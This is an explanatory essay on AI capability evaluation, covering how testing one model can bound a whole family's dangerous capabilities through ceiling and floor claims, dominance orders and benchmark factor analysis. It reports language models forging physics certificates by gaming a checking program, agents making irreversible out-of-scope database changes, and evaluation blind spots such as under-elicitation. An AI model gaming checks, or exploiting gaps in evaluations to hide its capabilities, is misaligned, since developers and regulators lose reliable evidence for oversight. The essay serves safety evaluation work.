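# Bounding the capabilities of a family of AI models by testing one of them

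## What it means to bound a set of models by testing one

Bounding a set of AI models by testing one of them means testing a single model thoroughly and inferring from the results what the others can or cannot do. Developers do this when they release several models at once. Outside evaluators do it when a company gives them access to only one model, and regulators do it when they accept a report on one model as evidence about related models. The inference saves a great deal of work, but it needs separate support because a test directly measures only the model being tested.

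OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, faced this problem in July 2026, when it launched three models together. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that launch, covers the flagship, Sol; a less expensive model, Terra; and the fastest and cheapest model, Luna. Each model comes in several strengths, depending on its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does before it answers. OpenAI plots each model's performance as a curve over reasoning effort.

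The most serious cybersecurity question was whether any of the models had reached "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's risk framework. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tested Sol on widely deployed, hardened software, using a large amount of computation. Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in standard configurations. OpenAI then extended this result to Terra and Luna because both are smaller and do worse on proxy tests such as its internal hacking exercises.

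That last step is the inference this report is about. A *family* is the set of models a claim is about, here Sol, Terra and Luna. The *reference model* is the member that evaluators test and use to draw conclusions about the rest, here Sol.

### What the tests measure

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when evaluators help it do its best. This help is called *elicitation*, and it includes better prompts, tools, more computation, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, run code and try again) and sometimes fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited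 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolding, but the example shows how much a low score can understate a model's capabilities.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as relevant misusers could. They must also match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model.

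A *threshold* is the capability level above which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes its thresholds, High and Critical, in words and then chooses test scores to represent them. One score for High capability in biology is 31% on a set of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. Sol scored 55.5%. For Critical capability, OpenAI used three tests of biological design, and Sol fell below the chosen score on all three. It had a correlation of 0.529 (threshold 0.600) in predicting how well variants of a viral shell package genetic material, a score of 7.6% (threshold 30%) in picking out proteins that bind, and a win rate of 13.7% (threshold 90%) in designing DNA sequences.

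OpenAI used those three as *rule-out tests*, which evaluators choose so that a low score shows a dangerous capability to be absent. A low score shows this only if anyone able to cause the harm could also pass the test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning for cyberattacks. The developer picks the easiest routes to serious harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target, on the theory that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a high concern elsewhere. It then turns each route into scorable tasks, fixes the test conditions and measures the model. The claim that the model cannot find flaws in real infrastructure, for instance, is replaced by the claim that it fails a set of hacking exercises. Goemans and colleagues call this *substitution* and state the assumption behind it. Applying Sol's result to Luna is another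 substitution, of one model for another, and it assumes that Luna cannot do anything Sol cannot.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can establish an upper limit on capability even for the model they test. They argue that evaluations yield only lower bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. They accept that when the concern is human misuse, evaluators only need to elicit more than attackers could, but they thought evaluators in 2024 fell short of that too. If they are right, a rule-out holds only for attackers with a certain amount of skill and money, and a good rule-out specifies how much.

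OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update on the family, describes testing capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", and later calls the company's evaluations a lower bound on potential capabilities. The two statements are compatible because the result at maximum effort should bound the same model's results at lower settings, while better elicitation could still raise the result at maximum effort.

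A model's *propensities* are the things it tends to do, such as refusing, deceiving or making careless errors, while its capabilities are the things it is able to do. The Code's drafters classed offensive hacking and knowledge of weapons as capabilities, and hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance as propensities. Capabilities and propensities need different tests. For the August update, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning settings and safety behaviour at the lowest, where the vast majority of usage happens.

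A bound on what the models in a family can do does not bound how they behave, because propensities don't necessarily vary with capability across the family. In the July results, Sol avoided overwriting a user's changes more often than Luna did (0.83 against 0.73), but Luna scored slightly better at avoiding disallowed extremist content (0.981 against 0.962, a gap that may be noise).

A model's propensities, such as a tendency to refuse, can also hide its capabilities. On a 60-question biology test, GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted its refusals as correct, it scored 83.8%.

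### What a family can contain

Models in a family differ most visibly in size, but different reasoning settings also count as separate members, because a capability ceiling that holds at low effort may fail at high effort. Developers keep adding settings. For example, OpenAI announced a new "max" level for its flagship in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol, and OpenAI's August cybersecurity results come from near-final checkpoints, not the launched models. Even a single product name can cover more than one model. After the August update, people who chose GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation got a newer version than people who chose it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

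Developers also keep versions with fewer safeguards. SecureBio tested a "railfree" Sol, which apparently lacked the usual refusals. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

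Other members appear after release. Customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and engineers distil it (train a smaller model to imitate its outputs) or compress it by storing its parameters at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A developer can define a family by a list ("Sol, Terra and Luna as released in July") or by a rule ("every model that anyone fine-tunes from Sol with less than a given amount of computation"). A rule includes models that nobody has built yet, so any claim about a family defined this way is partly a forecast.

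In the Code's glossary, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A signatory that reports on "the model" therefore makes a claim about a family of versions, whether or not it lists them.

### Why developers do not test every member

The main reason is time. The Code requires that evaluation teams have long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives 20 business days or more as a suitable length for most risks and methods. A family with three sizes, five reasoning settings for each size, and versions of each combination with and without safeguards has 30 members. Testing them one after another at 20 business days each would take a team 600 business days, well over two years, for one area of risk.

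The sum is an overestimate, because teams can work in parallel and need to design a test only once. But even a tenth of it would be too slow for the current pace of releases. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol under 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol under 29 September, five business days later. GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, 40 business days after GPT-6 Sol. The newspaper Amar Ujala counted 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 for the year (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026).

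Computation is the other constraint. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip. The search tested safeguards rather than capabilities, so it is only a rough guide to how much computation a serious adversarial search can use.

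Only some of this work grows with the number of models. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 laboratory protocols from their own practice, with three questions on each, and recruited 12 experts with PhDs to set a human baseline. That work is done once, and another model can then take the test with little extra effort. But long runs with heavy elicitation have to be repeated for every model, and people have to read what the model did in them each time. It is therefore reasonable to give every model the tests that take little extra work per model, and to give only one model the tests that take a lot. The GPT-5.6 card partly follows this pattern. OpenAI compared all three models on its hacking exercises, but it published only Sol's scores on the three Critical-level biology tests, and concluded from them that none of the three models needed Critical treatment.

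The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies through one model each. In a companion survey of what the companies had tested, the institute found no mention of cybersecurity testing for three of the models: DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### Ceiling claims and floor claims

Let *c(m)* be the capability of model *m* at some kind of task under stated elicitation, *F* the family and *L* a stated level of capability. A *ceiling claim* is that no model in the family can do more than *L*, so *c(m)* ≤ *L* for every *m* in *F*. A *floor claim* is that every model in the family can do at least *L*, so *c(m)* ≥ *L* for every *m* in *F*.

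For cybersecurity, OpenAI made a ceiling claim that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches Critical, and a floor claim that all three reach High. A developer relies on a ceiling when it releases a family without some costly safeguard. If the ceiling is wrong, it releases a dangerous model without enough protection. A floor can justify putting safeguards on the whole family, or relying on every member for a job such as recognising harmful requests. In the second case, the danger is that some member can't do the job well enough.

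"Testing one model" can mean testing the strongest member of the family, the weakest, or a typical one, such as the default that most people use. A result for the strongest can support an upper bound on the family's capabilities, and a result for the weakest can support a lower bound. A result for a typical member supports neither without further argument. The phrase "we tested the model" doesn't specify which member was tested. If OpenAI had measured hacking ability at ChatGPT's everyday setting, a low score would have described most conversations accurately, but a regulator would have learned little from it about what a determined attacker could do at a higher effort setting.

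Anyone who makes such an argument, or has to decide whether to accept one, needs answers to four questions.

1. What is the claim? It should be a ceiling or a floor, for a named capability, with a stated amount of elicitation. "GPT-5.6 is safe" is neither. "No GPT-5.6 model reaches Critical in cybersecurity" is a ceiling claim, and OpenAI's definition of Critical gives it content.

2. Of which set? OpenAI's July claim covered Sol, Terra and Luna as they then stood. The August versions of Sol and Luna needed an assessment of their own, and for part of it OpenAI relied on their similarity to the July versions.

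3. By what ordering? There has to be a reason to think that the reference model sits at the top of the family, or at the bottom for a floor. OpenAI cited size and proxy tests in cybersecurity. An order in one field need not hold in another, however: on the 60-question biology test Terra scored highest of the three, at 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. Benchmark comparisons also carry much of the weight in the Code's provision for "similarly safe or safer" models.

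4. With what margin? The *margin* is the distance required between the measured result and the threshold, to cover error and untested differences. On the face of it, Sol's 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600 leaves far less room than its 13.7% against 90%. Under the Code, signatories must build in a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment, but the provision contains no figure, so the developer has to choose the size and defend it.

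## Which model to test for which claim

Evaluators need to test the strongest model in a family to support a claim that no member exceeds some level of capability (a ceiling), and the weakest to support a claim that every member reaches some level (a floor). Both claims also depend on an assumption about how the tested model compares with the others.

The ceiling inference has two premises. Let *r* be the reference model. As before, *c(m)* is the capability of model *m*, *F* is the family and *L* is the stated level.

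1. No member does better than the reference model: *c(m)* ≤ *c(r)* for every *m* in *F*.
2. The reference model can do no more than the stated level: *c(r)* ≤ *L*.

So *c(m)* ≤ *L* for every *m* in *F*. OpenAI reasoned this way when it extended Sol's result on hardened software to Terra and Luna.

The floor inference reverses both inequalities. If every member does at least as well as the reference model (*c(m)* ≥ *c(r)*), and the reference model can do at least *L* (*c(r)* ≥ *L*), then every member can do at least *L*. OpenAI could have supported its claim that all three GPT-5.6 models reach High in cybersecurity with a good result from only the one weakest at hacking, provided it had reason to trust that this model was the weakest.

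We learn much less about the other models if the test comes out the other way. If the strongest model exceeds *L*, the smaller ones may still be well below it, and if the weakest model falls short of *L*, the others may still reach it.

| Tested model | Result | What follows about the family |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Can do no more than *L* | No member can do more than *L* |
| Strongest | Can do more than *L* | At least one member can do more than *L* |
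| Weakest | Can do at least *L* | Every member can do at least *L* |
| Weakest | Can't do *L* | At least one member can't do *L* |

A floor claim starts from firmer evidence than a ceiling claim because it rests on the reference model's success rather than its failure. Better prompts or tools could turn a failure into a success, but they could only lift a model that already succeeded further above *L*. However, Barnett and Thiergart caution that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. A model that answers exam questions about hacking may do worse on a live network, so a floor claim about live networks needs a test that resembles one.

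### What a test on the weakest member is good for

Evaluators can show that a capability is already widespread by testing the weakest member. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes convincing phishing emails, and a regulator asks whether the release would give criminals anything new. If the weakest model that anyone can already download writes such emails well, the stronger ones presumably can too, and criminals have had the ability for some time. This argument covers only the level of capability that evaluators tested. The weak model's emails are no evidence about whether the new model can also plan and run a whole fraud.

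A weaker model's success can also be enough to decide that every stronger model needs safeguards. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's launch announcement of March 2026, describes a decision that fits this pattern. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, as High in cybersecurity. It built that model's coding abilities into GPT-5.4 and treated GPT-5.4 as High too, with the corresponding protections. GPT-5.4 did not beat the earlier model on every test. It scored slightly higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test (57.7% against 56.8%), but slightly lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work (75.1% against 77.3%).

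A small doubt about the order matters little here. If GPT-5.4 had been slightly worse at hacking than the earlier model, OpenAI might have put some unnecessary safeguards on it. In a ceiling inference, getting the order wrong could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection, so a ceiling needs better evidence about the order.

Evaluators can also use an earlier model's result to decide where to test harder. Google DeepMind sets thresholds called critical capability levels, each preceded by a lower alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the company did additional cybersecurity testing on the next version, according to that version's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The new model was more capable than the old one and also passed the alert threshold, but it stayed below the critical level.

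### When the weakest member fails

A weak model's failure can easily look like evidence of safety. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes a design, and an ordinary physics program checks it and issues a certificate. They asked whether a model could get a certificate for a physically impossible goal, which they call forging a certificate.

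In one example, the goal fixes the masses of two stars at 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. The model must verify that their chirp mass, a quantity computed from the two masses, is 50 solar masses, although the true value is 28.1. If the program accepts any masses the model submits, the model can substitute a different pair whose chirp mass is 50 and get a certificate for the wrong system.

With a checking program of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash forged certificates on 2 of 25 impossible goals, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, forged 1. Vyas and Stoev then ran what they call a *capability-floor probe*, giving the same 25 goals to Llama 3.1 8B, which is roughly a tenth the size of the 70B model. It forged none, but it didn't refuse any either, although refusal was the right answer every time. In all 25 trials it read the program's reply, wrote more prose and stopped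 without reaching a verdict.

The checking program is not safe to use with all three models, since Gemini forged 10 certificates in 15 attempts on three astrophysics goals that invited the trick. Someone who tested only the 8B model might have concluded that the program was safe with all three, which would be a ceiling claim based on the weakest model. Vyas and Stoev decline to count the 8B result as evidence of safety. The counts on the 25 goals (0, 1 and 2) are too close together to separate the models. The way the 8B model failed is better evidence of a difference, because a model that never finishes the task has no chance to forge a certificate.

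Vyas and Stoev fixed the flaw by making the program read the masses from the goal and compute the chirp mass itself. Neither of the larger models then forged a certificate in 25 trials. Because no model can now supply the certified value, ruling out this kind of forgery no longer depends on which model is tested.

A weaker model's failure can support a ceiling if the stronger models' lead over it is limited. Suppose no member exceeds the reference model by more than a gap *g*, so that *c(m)* ≤ *c(r)* + *g*. If the reference model is at least *g* below the stated level *L*, so that *c(r)* ≤ *L* − *g*, then no member exceeds *L*.

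Google DeepMind relies on a gap like this, which it calls a safety buffer. If a model doesn't reach an alert threshold, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. Later models are usually stronger, so this assumes a limit on how much they improve between rounds.

Barnett and Thiergart think such assumptions are poorly supported. The gap between the warning signs and the dangerous capability may be smaller than a developer expects, or both may appear together. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once. In any case, a buffer helps only while the earlier model is below the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that threshold in cybersecurity, so Google DeepMind needed to test the next model directly.

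### Families without a single strongest model

The inferences so far assume that a family has one strongest member and one weakest. But in real families, one model is often better at some tasks and another at others.

One model *dominates* another on a set of tasks if it scores at least as high on every task in the set. Let *s(m, t)* be the score of model *m* on task *t*. Model *a* dominates model *b* when *s(a, t)* ≥ *s(b, t)* for every task *t* in the set.

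When every pair of models has a clear winner in this sense, the family forms a ladder. Otherwise it forms what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs have a winner and others don't. A *maximal member* is a model that no other member dominates, and a *minimal member* is a model that dominates no other member. A ladder has one of each, but a partial order can have several. (Two models with identical scores on every task dominate each other, so evaluators can treat them as a single model and test either.)

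For a ceiling claim, evaluators have to test every maximal member, and testing those is enough. Any model they leave out isn't maximal, so some other member dominates it. If that member isn't maximal either, another dominates it, and so on. Because the family is finite, this chain ends at a maximal member, which the evaluators have tested. If that member stays below the threshold on every task, so does the model they left out.

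A ceiling claim requires testing every maximal member. If evaluators skip one, none of the models they tested dominates it, and it may cross the threshold on the task where it is best. By the same reasoning, a floor claim requires testing every minimal member.

The argument fails for some families that a developer defines by a rule. If the family includes every future fine-tune of Sol, with no limit on computation, it may have no maximal member, because a stronger model could always follow. A limit on computation helps prevent this.

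In practice, evaluators work out the order from cheap benchmarks and use it to choose which models get the expensive test. They assume that a model which dominates another on the benchmarks would also do at least as well on the expensive test, which needs separate evidence. Adding a benchmark can break dominance between two models but never restore it, so a claim about many kinds of task usually requires testing more models than a claim about one narrow skill.

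### A worked example with three models

A regulator could list leading models from different companies as one family to ask what the best available models could do. In March 2026, for example, that family could have included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, compares the three on five benchmarks. ("SOTA" means "state of the art".) GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam consist of expert-level academic questions. The post counts Humanity's Last Exam as two benchmarks, one with tools such as web search and one without. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web.

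| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |

The scores for GPT-5.4 Pro match those OpenAI published. The scores for Gemini and Opus match those in Google DeepMind's table.

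GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than Opus on all five benchmarks, so it dominates Opus. GPT-5.4 Pro beat Gemini on four, but Gemini did better on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of Gemini and Opus, because Gemini beat Opus on four but Opus did better on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

The maximal members are therefore GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini, and the minimal members are Opus and Gemini. Gemini is on both lists because it neither dominates nor is dominated by any other model. For a ceiling claim, evaluators could skip Opus but would have to test Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro, even though Mahajan and a co-author found no published safety tests for GPT-5.4 Pro. For a floor claim, they could skip GPT-5.4 Pro.

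Some of the gaps are too small to be strong evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro leads Gemini by 0.1 points on GPQA Diamond, which is effectively a tie, but the two models would remain unordered whichever was ahead on that benchmark.

Two leads of 1.7 points affect which models need testing. Gemini leads GPT-5.4 Pro by that much on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and GPT-5.4 Pro would otherwise dominate Gemini. Opus leads Gemini by the same margin on the version with tools, and Gemini would otherwise dominate Opus. Without the first lead, GPT-5.4 Pro would be the only maximal member, and without the second, Opus would be the only minimal member. If both leads disappeared, GPT-5.4 Pro would dominate Gemini and Gemini would dominate Opus, so testing one model would be enough for each claim.

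The test set-ups also differed. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini ran at a "high" thinking setting and Opus at "max". According to a footnote in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, the companies' tools for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp may not be comparable. OpenAI used ChatGPT's own search tool for BrowseComp, and notes that scores from different dates also reflect changes in its search system and in the internet.

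When a gap is this small, or the set-ups differ this much, it is safer to treat the two models as unordered and test both. An unnecessary test takes time and money, but mistakenly excluding a maximal member could leave the most dangerous model untested. Google DeepMind did this in cybersecurity, testing Gemini 3.1 Pro both with and without Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode.

The five benchmarks also leave out coding. OpenAI listed no scores for GPT-5.4 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro or Terminal-Bench 2.0. Mahajan and the co-author call this the biggest gap in their case that GPT-5.4 Pro was the best model overall. They expect it would beat the other two at coding given enough computation, partly because of its ARC-AGI-2 score. They may well be right, but a score on abstract puzzles is a weak reason to leave Opus out of a hacking test. For a ceiling claim about cybersecurity, I would treat all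 three models as maximal until someone has compared them on relevant tasks.

The list of maximal members can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, claims that the model did better than any other on BrowseComp. A month later, the model had the lowest BrowseComp score of these three.

### Harms that shrink as capability grows

For misuse, the strongest model in a family is usually the most dangerous, because it gives an attacker the most help. For accidents, the weakest model may be the most dangerous, because it makes more mistakes when people rely on it. In that case, evaluators should test the weakest model to show that no model in the family causes more than a certain amount of accidental harm. This is a floor claim about competence, meaning that every model does the job at least well enough to avoid that harm.

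*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured harm of this kind. The benchmark puts AI models in the role of a forward-deployed engineer, whom a technology vendor sends to work inside a customer's organisation. Industry experts adapted its 95 tasks from real projects, such as a chat service for hospital triage and an after-sales system that can pay out claims. The model questions simulated staff, changes the customer's system and hands it over. Graders then run the changed system on data the model hasn't seen.

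A score of 0 means the customer is no better off than with the old system, and a score of 1 means the result matches a solution by experts. The graders deduct points for taking up the staff's time. Scores can fall below 0, for instance when the new system pays claims it should have refused.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score and did worse than doing nothing on 5 of the 95 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, did worse than doing nothing on 79. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra did so on 18 tasks and GPT-6 Luna on 63. Yang and colleagues write that a weak agent "is not a cheaper version of a strong one". A company that tested Opus, found that it rarely did harm, and then deployed Haiku to save money would make a serious mistake.

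The charge for staff time explains only part of the difference. Before that charge was deducted, the three leading models each left customers worse off on 1 to 4 tasks. Mistral Small 4, a small model from the French company Mistral, did so on 51, and Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking on 55.

The weakest model is harder to identify. Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking had the most tasks below 0. With extended thinking, it had the lowest average, at −0.35. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest average before the deduction, at −0.31. An evaluator who wanted a floor for the whole set would do best to test all three configurations.

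Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found a similar trend with a different kind of accident. Khurdi gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated databases for customer service and IT support, with 8 to 32 runs of each task, and compared the database before and after every run. An irreversible change outside the scope of the task counted as damage. Llama 3.1 8B caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. The four most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on 1 task each.

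Even so, a test on the weakest model might miss damage that the strongest one does. The weakest model may cause damage on more tasks, but those don't necessarily include every task where the strongest does. The strongest may also cause damage more often on a given task. In one task that required the model to get a review board's approval before making a change, Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs and Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16. The difference could easily be chance, and Khurdi doesn't rank the models by how often they cause damage, but these results don't support treating Haiku as the worst case on this task.

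The damage was also easy to miss in Opus itself. At a rate of 5 in 32, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time. Khurdi calculates that an evaluator would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Khurdi warns against concluding that capability caused the decline from 7 tasks to 1. The models came from six families and differed in training data and safety training as well as capability. Khurdi ranked them by size and release tier, which is only a rough guide to capability, and the models in the middle of the ranking were roughly level, at 2 or 3 tasks each. The runs on Opus and Haiku were exploratory, outside the part of the study that Khurdi designed to confirm its main findings. However, Opus had more runs than most other models, and so more chances to cause damage, which makes its low count more impressive.

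The comparison between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 in FDE-Gym has a similar weakness, because the two models differ in generation as well as size. Neither study shows that the smallest model in a family trained with the same recipe will always do the most accidental harm.

Some harms may be greatest in the middle of a family's capability range. Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to forge a certificate in Vyas and Stoev's probe. Similarly, a model can't damage a database if it can't operate one. A somewhat stronger model may be able to change the database without recognising that the change needs approval, while an even stronger one may stop and request approval. If harm rises and then falls with capability, testing the strongest and weakest models doesn't bound it, and evaluators have to test models in between.

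## How to show that the models are ordered

A ceiling claim needs evidence for its first premise, that no member does better than the reference model (*c(m)* ≤ *c(r)*), and a floor claim needs evidence that no member does worse (*c(m)* ≥ *c(r)*).

The order has to hold for every model in the family, on the capability that the claim is about. If the reference model beats nine of the other models but loses to the tenth, the ceiling fails for the tenth, even if the reference model does better on average.

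Finally, the order has to hold under equal elicitation, which means that evaluators work equally hard to get the best out of each model. The settings may differ between models, because settings that suit one can severely impair another. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cuts off a model's answer at a line break. Qwen3.6, an open model, produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, its score rose by 85.9 points.

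Berriche and colleagues then standardised the prompts, scoring and other settings across the benchmarks as far as they could. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved more than one place. On the SecEval benchmark, the old and new rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) An evaluator who ordered these models by their published scores could therefore have got much of the order wrong, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

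### Why one underlying ability gives one order

The usual reason to expect an order is that some models are more capable than others, whatever the task. *Item response theory* makes this idea precise. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. It assigns each student an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and estimates them together from the results.

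Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applies the theory to models and benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *t* as

σ(α*ₜ* (*Cₘ* − *Dₜ*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *Cₘ* is the model's ability and *Dₜ* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a more able model should score higher. The slope *αₜ* determines how quickly the score rises with ability.

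Epoch gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with an ability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model with an ability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, which should still score higher than the weaker model on both.

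This is true of any set of tasks that fits the formula. Suppose model *a* is at least as able as model *b*, so that *C_a* ≥ *C_b*. Subtracting the same difficulty from both sides and multiplying by a positive slope preserve the inequality. Since σ always rises, *a*'s expected score is at least as high as *b*'s. This holds for every task, so *a* dominates *b*, and the whole family is ordered. The argument works for a curve of any shape, as long as success depends on a single ability and rises with it on every task.

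The result is about expected scores, so a weaker model can still score higher on a particular test by luck. More importantly, Epoch's method allows only positive slopes and therefore assumes that more capable models do better on every benchmark, so a high index score can't confirm that assumption. Testing it requires checking how far the models' actual scores differ from the predicted ones.

Some formal work on safety testing also assumes a single scale. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) order tests by the severity of the danger they detect and assume that a system fails every test above its own level. They justify this order only tentatively, on the grounds that researchers expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve.

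### How a second ability breaks the order

Suppose that success at a task depends on two abilities, scientific knowledge *K* and skill at carrying out long tasks *A*. The expected score is σ(*w*₁*K* + *w*₂*A* − *D*), where *D* is the task's difficulty and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ differ between tasks. The following numbers are invented, and both tasks have a difficulty of 2.

| | Knowledge *K* | Long-task skill *A* | Biology questions (weights 1 and 0.2) | Network attack (weights 0.2 and 1) |
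|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 3.0 | 1.0 | 77% | 40% |
| Smaller model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45% | 45% |

The larger model has a higher average score, 58% against 45%, and does far better on the biology questions. But the smaller model does better at the network attack, so an upper bound on the family's hacking ability based on the larger model's score would be too low.

The larger model leads by 1.5 in knowledge and trails by 0.5 in long-task skill, so the smaller model does better on any task that gives long-task skill more than three times the weight of knowledge. If a benchmark collection contains no such task, the larger model will score higher on every benchmark in it, and the scores will not show that the order can reverse.

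A second ability doesn't cause a reversal if the larger model is at least as good in both abilities, because it then does at least as well on every task with positive weights. A developer who has trained several sizes on the same data with the same methods has some reason to expect the larger models to be at least as good in both. There is less reason to expect this when one of the models has been trained further on coding or computer use, because that training may improve one ability without improving the other.

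### The evidence for a general factor

Researchers look for a common ability in many models' scores on many benchmarks. One method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If the first component captures most of the variation and every benchmark has a positive weight in it, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a related method, analyzes only the variation that benchmarks share.

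Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *Safetywashing*, with 12 benchmarks of language, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 models tuned for chat. Those models are now old, and they ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Such a wide range makes it easy to find a common factor, because the largest models beat the smallest at almost everything.

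The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a newer and more varied collection of benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the index and found that the first component captured about half the variance, with all its weights positive. The analysis included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks and filled in their missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

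The second component was much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models with high scores on it were, for their overall level, good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and mathematics. The component was called "Claudiness" because five Claude models had the highest scores. GPT-5 had the lowest. This resembles the invented example above, but with real models from different developers instead of two model sizes.

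Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch's analysis counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

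A ceiling claim depends on the models' order on ordinary benchmarks carrying over to dangerous tasks that nobody has tested. It should carry over in a deep world, but in a contingent world it does so only if the developer has put similar work into the relevant ability for every member of the family. There, a customer could fine-tune the smallest model to outperform the largest at one task while barely changing its general score.

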